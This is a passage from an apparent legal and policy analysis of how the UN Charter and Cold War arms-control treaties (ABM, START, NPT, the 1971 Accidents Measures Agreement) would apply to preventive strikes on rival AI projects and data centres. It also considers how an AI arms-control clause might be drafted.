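Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territory or political independence. States generally accept only two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs".

Customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, also requires force to be necessary and proportionate. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, explains that a state may not use force if negotiation, sanctions or better defences could reasonably be expected to stop the attack. Most scholars take proportionate force to mean no more than the state needs to stop the attack.

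The words "if an armed attack occurs" seem to require a state to wait until it is attacked. Those who think it can act sooner usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This became the classic test of whether an attack is imminent. Roscini reads it strictly, requiring that the attack be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. A pre-emptive attack might pass this test, but a preventive one cannot.

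States still disagree about whether even the *Caroline* test is part of the law, according to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller in *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, rejects any reading of Article 51 that goes beyond its text. The United States and some other countries accept self-defence against an imminent attack. A few go further and argue that a state may strike even if the attack is not close in time, if this is its last window of opportunity to defend itself. Heller counts at most four states that have claimed this right: the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia and probably Israel.

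Supporters of the wider reading argue that waiting could be catastrophic when the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* describes a trend towards judging imminence by the whole context, not only by time. Heller replies that this test has no clear limits, and uses the work of Michael Schmitt, one of its main defenders, to show this. In 2022 Schmitt wrote that a state may strike first only if the enemy is able to attack and has decided to, and the defender will have no later chance to respond effectively. By this standard, Russia's invasion of Ukraine was illegal. In 2025, when Israel attacked Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, Schmitt thought it reasonable to count a capability that Iran was likely to acquire in the near term. Heller asks whether "near term" means a week, a month or a year.

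The three readings give different answers for an attack on a rival's AI project.

| What Article 51 requires | Rival is months from a decisive capability | Rival is about to attack with it |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that has begun | Illegal | Illegal |
| An imminent attack | Illegal | Legal if nothing else would stop it |
| A last window of opportunity, as Schmitt put it in 2022 | Illegal | Legal |
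| A last window of opportunity, as Schmitt put it in 2025 | Arguable if the rival has decided to attack | Legal |

The condition in the bottom row is hard to meet because a rival that is still building its AI may not have decided to attack. In that case, even Schmitt's more permissive version would not justify a first strike, unless the attacker could treat years of hostility as proof that the rival had decided to attack.

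### Building a decisive capability

A state does not break the Charter by building a decisive AI capability. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, addressed limits on armaments in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case Nicaragua brought over US support for the Contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan ports. The United States complained that Nicaragua's armed forces were excessively large and that their size proved aggressive intent. The Court declined to consider this complaint because only rules that a state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise, can limit its armaments, and it said this holds for all states without exception (para. 269).

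No state has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may be. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it does not apply to national defence. Treaties on particular weapons still apply when AI helps to produce those weapons, so a state that used AI to design a biological weapon would break the ban on biological weapons. No such treaty bans an AI system that could find submarines or break into command networks.

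In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice declined to hold that merely possessing them amounts to a threat of force. By the same reasoning, a government would not break Article 2(4) by announcing that its AI can disable a rival's missiles. But a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful, so the government would break the Charter if it ordered the rival to close its AI laboratories or be attacked, even if no attack followed. The last step of the dominance doctrine, in which the winner shuts down every other AI programme, is therefore illegal whether it is done by threat or by force.

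### Using it

If the leader sank a rival's submarines and destroyed its missile silos, this would plainly be an armed attack, even if AI had found the targets or flown the drones. The Court held in its 1996 opinion that the Charter's rules apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon. The UN General Assembly confirmed in December 2024 that international law, including the Charter, applies to military AI. The victim would have a right to defend itself, but a successful disarming strike would leave it little means of doing so.

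Cyber operations are harder to classify. In the *Nicaragua* case, the Court distinguished an armed attack from lesser uses of force by its scale and effects. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, a study by legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. If they match those of an armed attack, the victim may respond with force. Code that opened a dam and drowned people downstream would qualify as an armed attack. The experts considered the Stuxnet worm, which wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010, a use of force, but they disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

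On this view, a state can suffer an illegal use of force but have no right to respond with force, because the operation was too small. Roscini notes that the United States rejects this distinction and treats every unlawful use of force as an armed attack. An operation against American networks could therefore lead to a military response that many other states would consider illegal.

Much of what a disarming strike requires could fall below either threshold. A government uses no force when it searches satellite images for missile trucks with AI, breaks a rival's codes to read its messages, or steals the weights of the rival's best model. The last two may violate the rival's sovereignty, but states disagree about when spying does so. An article in Lawfare points out that governments have long resisted strict rules on spying, and now have a strong interest in them because they regard model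 weights as national security assets. It is similarly unclear when a state violates sovereignty by hiding malware in a foreign network for later use.

The hardest case is an operation that blinds an early-warning system for half an hour and then lets it recover. The operation destroys nothing and kills nobody, so it may not be an armed attack if judged by its direct effects alone. But if missiles follow, it was the start of one. The defender would have to decide whether an attack had begun before any missile arrived.

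The 1996 opinion also affects what the defender could do next. The Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. However, the judges split evenly on the most important paragraph, which passed only on the president's casting vote and left open whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. A government that detected an attack on its whole nuclear force could claim to be in that position, even if the attacker had so far used only software. The proportionality rule would not limit it to a software response, because the test is what it needs to stop the attack. But the opinion concerns the means of self-defence, and does not establish that a state may strike because its survival might be in danger next year.

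### Bombing the data centres first

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the prediction that capable states would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed to endanger their survival. Carrying out such a threat with missiles would be an armed attack under most readings of the Charter, and the leading state could lawfully hit back. To justify the strike, the attacker would have to show that it was acting in self-defence. Past attacks on weapons programmes suggest that most lawyers would not accept that claim.

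The closest precedent is Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel bombed in June 1981, before it had started operating. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026), Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, recalls the American explanation that there was no evidence Iraq was planning an attack, and that the "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not enough to justify force. An unfinished AI project would be much like the reactor, because it would have civilian uses as well as military ones and its owner might have no plan to attack anyone.

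When Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, there was little protest. *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by Terry Gill, a professor of military law, attributes this to secrecy. Israel kept quiet about the attack, and Syria kept quiet about a reactor it had not declared. Gill does not think this silence created a right to destroy other countries' weapons programmes, because customary law changes only when states accept a practice as legal. Attacks on data centres could also be secret, especially if they looked like accidents, so they might attract little condemnation without becoming lawful.

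In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over stockpiles of banned weapons that turned out not to exist. For legal authority they relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions, not on self-defence. Gill cites the international reaction as evidence that most states reject preventive war. The mistake about the weapons is as relevant to AI as the legal argument, because a government would find it harder to tell from outside what a model can do than what weapons Iraq had. Iraq had been under UN inspection for much of the previous decade, while no inspectors visit AI laboratories.

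Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them about a week later. Israel told the Security Council that it had used the last window of opportunity to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Gill objects that there was no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack, and that negotiations were continuing. The strikes also left the attackers less sure of what Iran had. Xu (2025), in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*, reports that in mid-September international inspectors still could not account for about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, because they had not been able to visit key sites since the attacks. A state that bombed a data centre could be even less sure of what its rival still had, since model weights are much easier to copy and hide than uranium.

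The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) describes a 10 March letter to the Security Council in which the United States claimed to be defending itself and Israel. The U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) then gave a fuller justification. It argues that both countries were already in an armed conflict with Iran, so they did not need to justify each new round of attacks. This argument does not rely on showing that an attack was imminent. Finucane replies that President Trump had declared the 2025 war over, and that even during a conflict, a state must show that force is necessary.

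The argument from an ongoing conflict would not help the United States or China justify bombing the other's data centres, because they are not at war. But in a footnote to its memorandum, the State Department argues that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack by a hostile state may come before that state has a nuclear weapon. Applied to superintelligence, the same reasoning would let a trailing state bomb its rival's laboratories. The memorandum limits the argument to openly hostile or "rogue" regimes, but each government would decide for itself which rivals fit that description.

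*The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026), by Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, describes a large gap between lawyers' and governments' views of the February attack. Most international lawyers who commented thought it illegal, but Canada and Australia supported it within hours, and Germany's chancellor said it was not the time to lecture allies. Spain, China and Russia condemned it. Shany and Cohen suggest that governments may be returning to a nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, which let a state do whatever its survival required. They see traces of this right in the 1996 opinion's passage on survival, but think the right is far too easy to abuse. A reply, *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026), calls the attack a war of aggression and says experts agree that it broke the Charter.

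A state that is behind in AI could make the same appeal to survival. In the model of preventive war described earlier, the Charter can discourage such a state only by making the consequences of attacking worse. In 1981 those consequences included a unanimous condemnation that even Israel's main ally supported. In 2026 several allies offered support or declined to judge. Iran's own conduct, including the killing of thousands of protesters that January, explains some of the difference, so an attack on American or Chinese data centres might not get the same reception. Still, the difference suggests that the political consequences of breaking the rule depend heavily on who breaks it and against whom.

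### When a data centre is a lawful target

Iran's response to the February attack first tested how the law of armed conflict applies to data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting such centres. *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) describes failures in banking and payment services, and a regional taxi and delivery platform that took 48 hours to recover fully.

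Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to highlight the centres' support for the enemy's military and intelligence work. An Iranian news agency then listed dozens of other facilities in the region as suitable targets, including some belonging to Microsoft and Google (The Intercept, 2026). Nobody has shown publicly that any army was using the Amazon centres.

The law treats an object as civilian unless it makes an effective contribution to military action, through its nature, location, use or intended use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply this test to data centres in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Even if its owner has a contract with an army, a data centre meets the test only if the centre itself serves the armed forces, for example by processing intelligence or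 running the software that selects targets.

Whether an AI project qualifies as a military objective depends largely on timing. A data centre that is training a model for the armed forces can qualify, because intended use counts as well as current use. A centre that trained a military model last year but now runs only shopping websites does not qualify, because destroying it would not affect the model. A commercial laboratory whose work might one day have military uses does not qualify either, because the military advantage of attacking it must be more than speculative. This last case matters most in a race to superintelligence, where a private company may be developing a general system whose military uses nobody has yet decided on.

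An attacker that is unsure whether a data centre is being used for military purposes must treat it as civilian. Buzatu (2026) explains in *Bombing Clouds* that this rule is hard to apply to cloud computing because providers move work between sites according to demand, and outsiders cannot see which site is running what. The attacker must still do everything feasible to check how a site is being used before striking it. Some reports said Iran bombed the centres to find out what they were for, but Klonowska and Schmitt point out that it could not lawfully bomb them for that purpose.

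Many data centres serve both civilians and armed forces. Military use usually makes the whole building a military objective, but the attacker must still avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel hold that damage to civilian servers inside the building does not count in this comparison. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that it does, and that the attacker must use a more precise method if it can, such as a cyber operation against the military servers alone. Both sides would count foreseeable deaths, such as those of patients whose hospital lost the systems it needed to treat them, but not the inconvenience of a banking app that stops working. Backups also affect the comparison, because destroying one of several copies brings less military advantage.

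Klonowska and Schmitt could not judge whether the Amazon strikes were lawful without knowing who was using the data centres. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concludes that the strikes risk being indiscriminate and unlawful.

Governments are supposed to reduce the danger to civilians by keeping military work away from civilian facilities where feasible. South Korea built a separate data centre for its armed forces, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. A government that moved its most advanced AI project to a military site would also protect civilians, but the site would then clearly be a lawful target in wartime. UNIDIR warns that if the government used computers in a neutral country instead, an enemy might feel compelled to attack there and widen the war.

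A war that began over something else could therefore give a government a legal opportunity to stop a rival's AI project. In peacetime, the Charter forbids bombing the project. If the project's owner launched an armed attack, however, the victim could lawfully strike any data centre supporting the owner's forces, provided the strike was necessary and proportionate.

### Whether a law that covers every weapon is enough

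The Charter already forbids the leader to attack with a decisive capability and a rival to make a preventive attack on the leader's laboratories, which gives it a large advantage over a new treaty on AI. Because it names no weapon, it also covers weapons invented later, and governments do not have to agree on what superintelligence is before it applies. They would have to negotiate an AI treaty, which could take longer than building the system. One argument is that any state that would break the Charter to gain permanent dominance would break an AI treaty too, so a new treaty would add little.

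This argument is right about what the Charter covers but leaves out enforcement. The United States and China, which lead in AI, can each veto Security Council action against them, as can Russia, Britain and France. After the Court ruled against the United States in *Nicaragua*, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. Shany and Cohen believe that years of paralysis in the Council helped persuade governments to act outside the law. A veto does not remove the right of self-defence, and other states may still help the victim if the attacker has left them able to.

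Enforcement also depends on knowing who attacked. Investigators can track a missile, but they can need weeks or months to trace a cyber operation. Roscini notes that the law allows some delay for this reason, but if the attack is over and no more are likely, a late response starts to look like illegal revenge. The victim also needs evidence. In 2003 the Court rejected American claims of self-defence for attacks on Iranian oil platforms and ships, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran laid the mine that damaged one of its warships. If an attack on a command network left only minutes to respond, a government might be tempted to let software identify the attacker and strike back. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) includes this kind of automated self-defence among the ways in which AI could start a war. Roscini doubts that programmers could write the tests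 of necessity and proportionality into code, since both depend on judgements about what is reasonable in the circumstances.

The most important legal gap comes earlier, in the years when states prepare for war. Lubin's *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* divides these preparations into developing arms, placing forces and malware in advance, gathering intelligence, and training soldiers. Existing law regulates each of them only lightly. The Charter's rules on threats and intervention are vague. International criminal law covers the planning of aggression, but prosecutors must meet a very high standard. The law of armed conflict contains a few peacetime duties, such as reviewing new weapons, but not all states have accepted them. Lubin proposes a body of law on just preparation for war, which could be created through new treaties or broader readings of existing ones.

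Lubin is mainly concerned with design errors, such as a drone trained on rural battles that later mistakes city dwellers for fighters. A decisive AI capability could create a different danger even if it worked perfectly, because completing it would change the balance of power. The leader could train the system, map its rival's forces and plant malware in their networks without committing an armed attack. Under the Charter, the rival would have to wait during these preparations, and it might no longer be able to use force by the time it had a clear right to do so.

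## Nuclear treaties written to reduce the incentive to strike first

The Charter forbids a disarming strike but leaves states free to prepare for one. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some of these preparations. Their most ambitious attempt was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, including kinds that nobody had yet invented.

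### Why the two sides limited their defences

Missile defences are most useful to the side that strikes first. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds 200 perfect interceptors. If the other side attacks with everything it has, 800 warheads still get through. But if the side with the interceptors attacks first and destroys 800 warheads on the ground, it can stop all 200 that the victim fires back. A rival that sees such a defence being built has good reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis.

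The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* describes the reasoning of the time. Without national defences, each side stayed open to retaliation, even by relatively few missiles, so neither could expect to gain from attacking first. The treaty let each country defend its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, then shut the site down within months of activating it because it cost too much for the little protection it offered.

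The treaty did not limit the other things an attacker needs, such as a way to find submarines. The American negotiators knew this. According to *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), they told the Soviet side that later talks should reduce the threats to both countries' retaliatory forces. They added that the United States might have grounds to withdraw if these talks produced no fuller agreement within five years. The talks produced none in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

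### A rule for weapons nobody had invented

Article II of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) defined a missile defence broadly, as any system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", and added that such systems were "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Neither side could see inside the other's laboratories, so both understood the ban on development to begin when a component left the laboratory for field tests.

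Some equipment built for other purposes, such as an air-defence missile, might also work against nuclear warheads. Article VI therefore prohibited giving other missiles and radars this ability, or testing them "in an ABM mode". The American delegation said it would count an interceptor as tested in this way if, for instance, it flew against a target that moved like a long-range missile. For large radars, the two sides agreed that, with some exceptions, the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million. Each country could watch test flights and estimate the size of radars from outside the other's territory.

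The hardest case was a defence that used no interceptors, such as a laser. The heads of the two delegations covered this in Agreed Statement D, which they initialled on the day of the signing. If either country created a system "based on other physical principles" that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the two would discuss specific limits on it and add them to the treaty by amendment. Until then, neither could deploy the new system, because the treaty allowed only those three components at the permitted sites.

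The State Department (1972) also told President Nixon in a report that a party could add new devices to its permitted defences as long as they only assisted the interceptors, launchers and radars and could not replace any of them.

### The dispute over what the rule meant

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence that included lasers and other weapons in space. Most American experts thought the treaty prohibited both testing and deploying such weapons in space. On 6 October 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed development and testing and prohibited only deployment.

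This became known as the broad reading because it left the United States more freedom. Its supporters argued that Statement D would be pointless if the treaty covered every kind of missile defence. They concluded that the main text covered only the technology of 1972, and that Statement D prohibited only the deployment of anything newer. Defenders of the narrow reading replied that Article II defined missile defences by their function, whatever the technology. They said the word "currently" showed that the negotiators expected the technology to change.

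Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, examined the public record clause by clause and found the broad reading more plausible. The treaty's main text alone favoured the narrow reading, but Statement D outweighed it. The Soviet negotiators had also repeatedly resisted American attempts to cover future technology, which would make little sense if they thought the treaty already covered it. John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser, thought this conclusion absurd. The Soviet Union was good at building existing systems in large numbers, while the United States was ahead in new technology, so it would have been strange for Soviet leaders to accept a permanent ban on their own strengths and leave the Americans free to develop theirs.

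Senator Sam Nunn had another answer to the argument that Statement D would be pointless. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Interpreting the ABM Treaty*, Nunn found that the Soviet side had accepted the Article V restrictions by September 1971. The later talks that produced Statement D concerned new types of defence at fixed sites on land, which Article V did not mention. Nunn also concluded that the Senate clearly understood in 1972 that it was approving a ban on developing weapons like those in SDI.

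Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan, thought the legal question was ambiguous. His memorandum *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, written the day after McFarlane's appearance, also warned about reading single sentences in isolation. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, when the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which another agreed statement permitted. The American complaint depended on the purpose of the treaty as a whole, which the broad reading played down. Moscow admitted in 1989 that the radar was a violation.

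Five days after McFarlane spoke, Reagan settled the matter for the time being by deciding that the broad reading was "fully justified" but that SDI would stay within the narrow one (White House, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program*, 1985). The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading on 13 July 1993, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The clause about new technology therefore restrained SDI for as long as the treaty lasted, even though the two governments had never been sure they meant the same thing by it. Congress and the allies were a large part of the reason. Nitze advised against quarrelling with them over freedom the programme would not need for years.

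Nitze and Rhinelander later agreed that the argument over broad and narrow readings had missed the main problem of deciding when a new device counts as a component of a missile defence. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* describes an idea Nitze had discussed with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov. The two countries would list new technologies, such as lasers and particle beams, and set a capability threshold for each, as they had already done for radars.

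They never wrote such a list into the treaty. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, which took effect on 13 June 2002. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the notice, which says that terrorists and other states were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and that the United States needed defences against them. The notice does not accuse Russia of anything. The treaty allowed for amendments, but the Bush administration never proposed any.

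The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty also led Russia to abandon START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. These missiles increase the incentive to strike first. If an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a missile silo, one missile carrying ten warheads can destroy five similar missiles and the 50 warheads on them. If every missile carries only one warhead, the attacker uses up two missiles for each one it destroys. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, which had not yet taken effect.

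### What an AI clause would have to say

If the ABM Treaty were still in force, it would prohibit some of what an AI-assisted attacker might want. The tens of thousands of orbital interceptors that Pimpale describes would violate Article V, regardless of their design or guidance. So would any space-based interceptors for Golden Dome, the national missile defence that President Trump announced in January 2025. But the treaty would not restrict using AI to find submarines or break into command networks, because neither is a defence against missiles.

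An equivalent rule for AI might read: "Neither party shall deploy a system, whatever its technology, that can locate, disable or destroy enough of the other's nuclear forces, warning systems or command networks to prevent retaliation, unless the parties have agreed on specific limits." This rule defines the weapon by what it does, as Article II of the ABM Treaty does, and keeps new systems out of service until both sides agree, as Statement D does. To avoid a dispute like the one in 1985, it would also have to state whether development and testing are allowed.

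The word "can" would cause the most trouble. The ABM Treaty drew the line between research and testing roughly where each side could begin to observe the other's work. Software need never cross that line, because a developer can test an AI system against simulated submarines and networks in the building where it was trained, where a rival's satellites can't observe the test. Nitze and Velikhov's thresholds would be just as hard to apply. Anyone can calculate a radar's power from its physical properties, but an AI model's measured ability depends on the tools and instructions its testers give it. A realistic test would also require one country to show the other how well its own submarines and launchers are hidden.

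The exception for devices that only assist would be another weakness. A clause that copied the 1972 distinction would permit an AI system that searched satellite images for a rival's missile trucks, because the system would do the work of human analysts and would not replace any weapon. A stricter clause could also restrict the image analysis that governments use to check that rivals are keeping arms agreements. The 1972 negotiators exempted large radars used for such checks, and the Soviet Union defended its Krasnoyarsk radar under a similar exemption.

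The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let a party withdraw on six months' notice. A national missile defence would have taken many years to build, so this gave the other side plenty of time to respond. In AI, the leader's advantage may last only six months. A party could prepare a system in secret, give notice and deploy it on the day its obligations ended. Perry World House (2026) argues that people overstate the problem of speed, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly and an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years. This is convincing for weapons that need new equipment and training, but less so for better software that an intelligence agency can run on images it already has.

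The American withdrawal also shows how a treaty between two countries can fail because of a third. If the United States and China agreed on an AI clause, a programme in another country could give either of them a reason to withdraw, even if both had complied.

### Limits that inspectors could count

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and New START of 2010 limited offensive weapons instead of defences. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and launchers twice a year, gave each missile a unique number, and notified each other when they moved or destroyed one.

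American and Russian inspectors then checked the lists. They could make up to 18 visits a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened its front end to show how many warheads it carried. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, because the inspectors only needed to count them. Each side also used satellites to watch the other's bases, and the treaty prohibited interfering with those satellites or hiding weapons from them.

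The inspectors did not have to catch every small breach. A side that secretly exceeded the limit by 5% would have had about 78 extra warheads, too few to disarm a rival with hundreds of warheads on submarines. Building a much larger secret force would have required factories, bases and crews that the other side would probably have noticed.

An AI capability has no unit that inspectors could count in this way. A state would need to hide only one copy of a decisive system, which would take up a few racks of storage. The number of copies also matters less than what the system can do. Inspectors could count the chips that train and run it, but unlike a warhead count, the same chip count would represent more capability as algorithms improved. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, the rate Aschenbrenner uses, a fixed number of chips can do the work of about ten times as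 many after two years.

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, compares computing power with nuclear material in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Physics largely determines how much plutonium or enriched uranium a bomb needs, so inspectors know roughly what amount would be dangerous. For plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses eight kilograms. Nobody can give a similar figure for computing power, because the danger also depends on data, training methods and the design of the system. Private companies also make and own most of the chips, while governments have kept control of the nuclear material in weapons programmes.

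Under New START, a party that believed a new kind of strategic offensive arm was emerging could raise the matter in the treaty's consultative commission. This provision was weaker than Statement D because it gave the party a right to a discussion but did not keep the weapon out of service in the meantime. An AI model would also have been hard to classify as a strategic offensive arm. An AI system that found a rival's hidden launchers could change the nuclear balance without altering any number the treaty limited.

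New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. The parties had not inspected missile bases under it since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, almost six years earlier, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. Perry World House names that war and American concern about China's growing arsenal as the main obstacles to an extension.

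Just after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. No agreement followed. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for another year. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington was not interested and wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 October, Trump offered to discuss nuclear disarmament with the Russian and Chinese presidents. Russia replied that it could not ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. A treaty that met all these demands would involve five countries instead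 of New START's two.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) covers far more countries. Nearly every state belongs to it, including China. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Panda describes the treaty as a three-part bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and inspectors check that they do not divert it to weapons. The five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to work towards disarmament.

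The Non-Proliferation Treaty applies to AI only where AI helps someone acquire a nuclear weapon. Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to help any state without nuclear weapons "in any way" to make them, so one of the five would violate it by knowingly supplying an AI system for this purpose. Article II would apply to the state that built the bomb. Inspectors check nuclear material and have no authority to examine AI models or data centres.

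The NPT does much less between the five nuclear-weapon states. Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It does not limit the number of warheads, restrict how the five aim or use them, or prohibit a state from developing ways to find and destroy a rival's. The United States or China could build an AI system designed to disarm the other without breaking any specific rule in the treaty. Critics could argue that this violated the duty to negotiate in good faith, but Article VI has no deadline or enforcement procedure.

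The parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review it. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without consensus on a final document, and so did the 2026 conference in May, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. This latest failure did not change anyone's obligations under the treaty, and a final document would have been only a political commitment. But the failure suggests that the parties would struggle to extend the NPT to a subject as contentious as AI.

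### The duty to report interference with warning systems

The provision closest to an AI-enabled attack is in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, often called the Accidents Measures Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971. Each country promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and to tell the other at once about certain dangerous events. These include signs of interference with missile-warning systems or their communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war.

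The agreement does not specify how the interference happens, so it covers AI as well as jamming or sabotage. Suppose hackers used an AI system to blind Russia's early-warning radars for half an hour. Whether or not this counted as an armed attack, Russia would have to notify the United States as soon as it saw signs of interference that could lead to nuclear war. If the hackers worked for a third country or a criminal group, the United States could reply that it was not responsible and had not launched anything, which could prevent a disastrous mistake.

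If the United States was behind the attack, the call would achieve much less. The agreement requires notification but does not prohibit the interference, and a government in the middle of a disarming strike would presumably lie. Even an honest denial might not convince Russia, which could not verify it in the few minutes it had to decide whether to fire. The duty to notify also covers only warning systems and their communications, not the networks that carry launch orders to submarines.

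Until it expired in February, New START banned interference with the satellites that monitored the treaty. The ban could also have given early-warning satellites a little more protection, if the same satellites helped to verify the treaty's limits.

The 1971 agreement has no end date, and neither side has announced that it is leaving. Three later agreements, which also have no end date, support it.

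| Agreement between the United States and Russia | What the parties must do | How it might apply to an AI-enabled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Report signs of interference with warning systems | A cyber operation blinds radars or cuts their communications |
| Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | Consult urgently if there is a risk of nuclear conflict | One side believes the other is preparing to disarm it |
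| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Keep a permanent link for notifications | Either side needs to send an urgent explanation |
| Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement, 1988 | Announce launches of long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead | A faulty or hacked sensor makes a planned test look like an attack |

The risk reduction centres make the other duties easier to carry out. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) explain that staff test the line every two hours and can send messages that no treaty requires. The two governments could therefore use the centres to warn each other about an AI system that was behaving unexpectedly, without negotiating a new agreement.

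China is not a party to any of these four agreements. It has had an agreement with Russia on missile launches since 2009, but it has no treaty with the United States that limits nuclear weapons or requires either country to report interference with warning systems. The two countries most likely to build a decisive AI capability have therefore never owed each other even the modest duties that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in 1971.

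## Bans on whole classes of weapon: biological, chemical and environmental

The United States and China both belong to three conventions that ban whole classes of weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibit members from making or keeping these weapons. The Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977, prohibits members from using natural forces such as storms or earthquakes as weapons against each other. The drafters wanted all three bans to cover future inventions, and an AI treaty would have to do the same.

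### Banning a purpose

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons both use a general-purpose criterion, a rule that bans any biological agent or toxic chemical that a state holds for a forbidden purpose. A list of forbidden substances would work poorly because some of these substances also have peaceful uses. Laboratories grow anthrax to test vaccines, and phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is now used to make plastics. A list would also miss anything that scientists discovered later.

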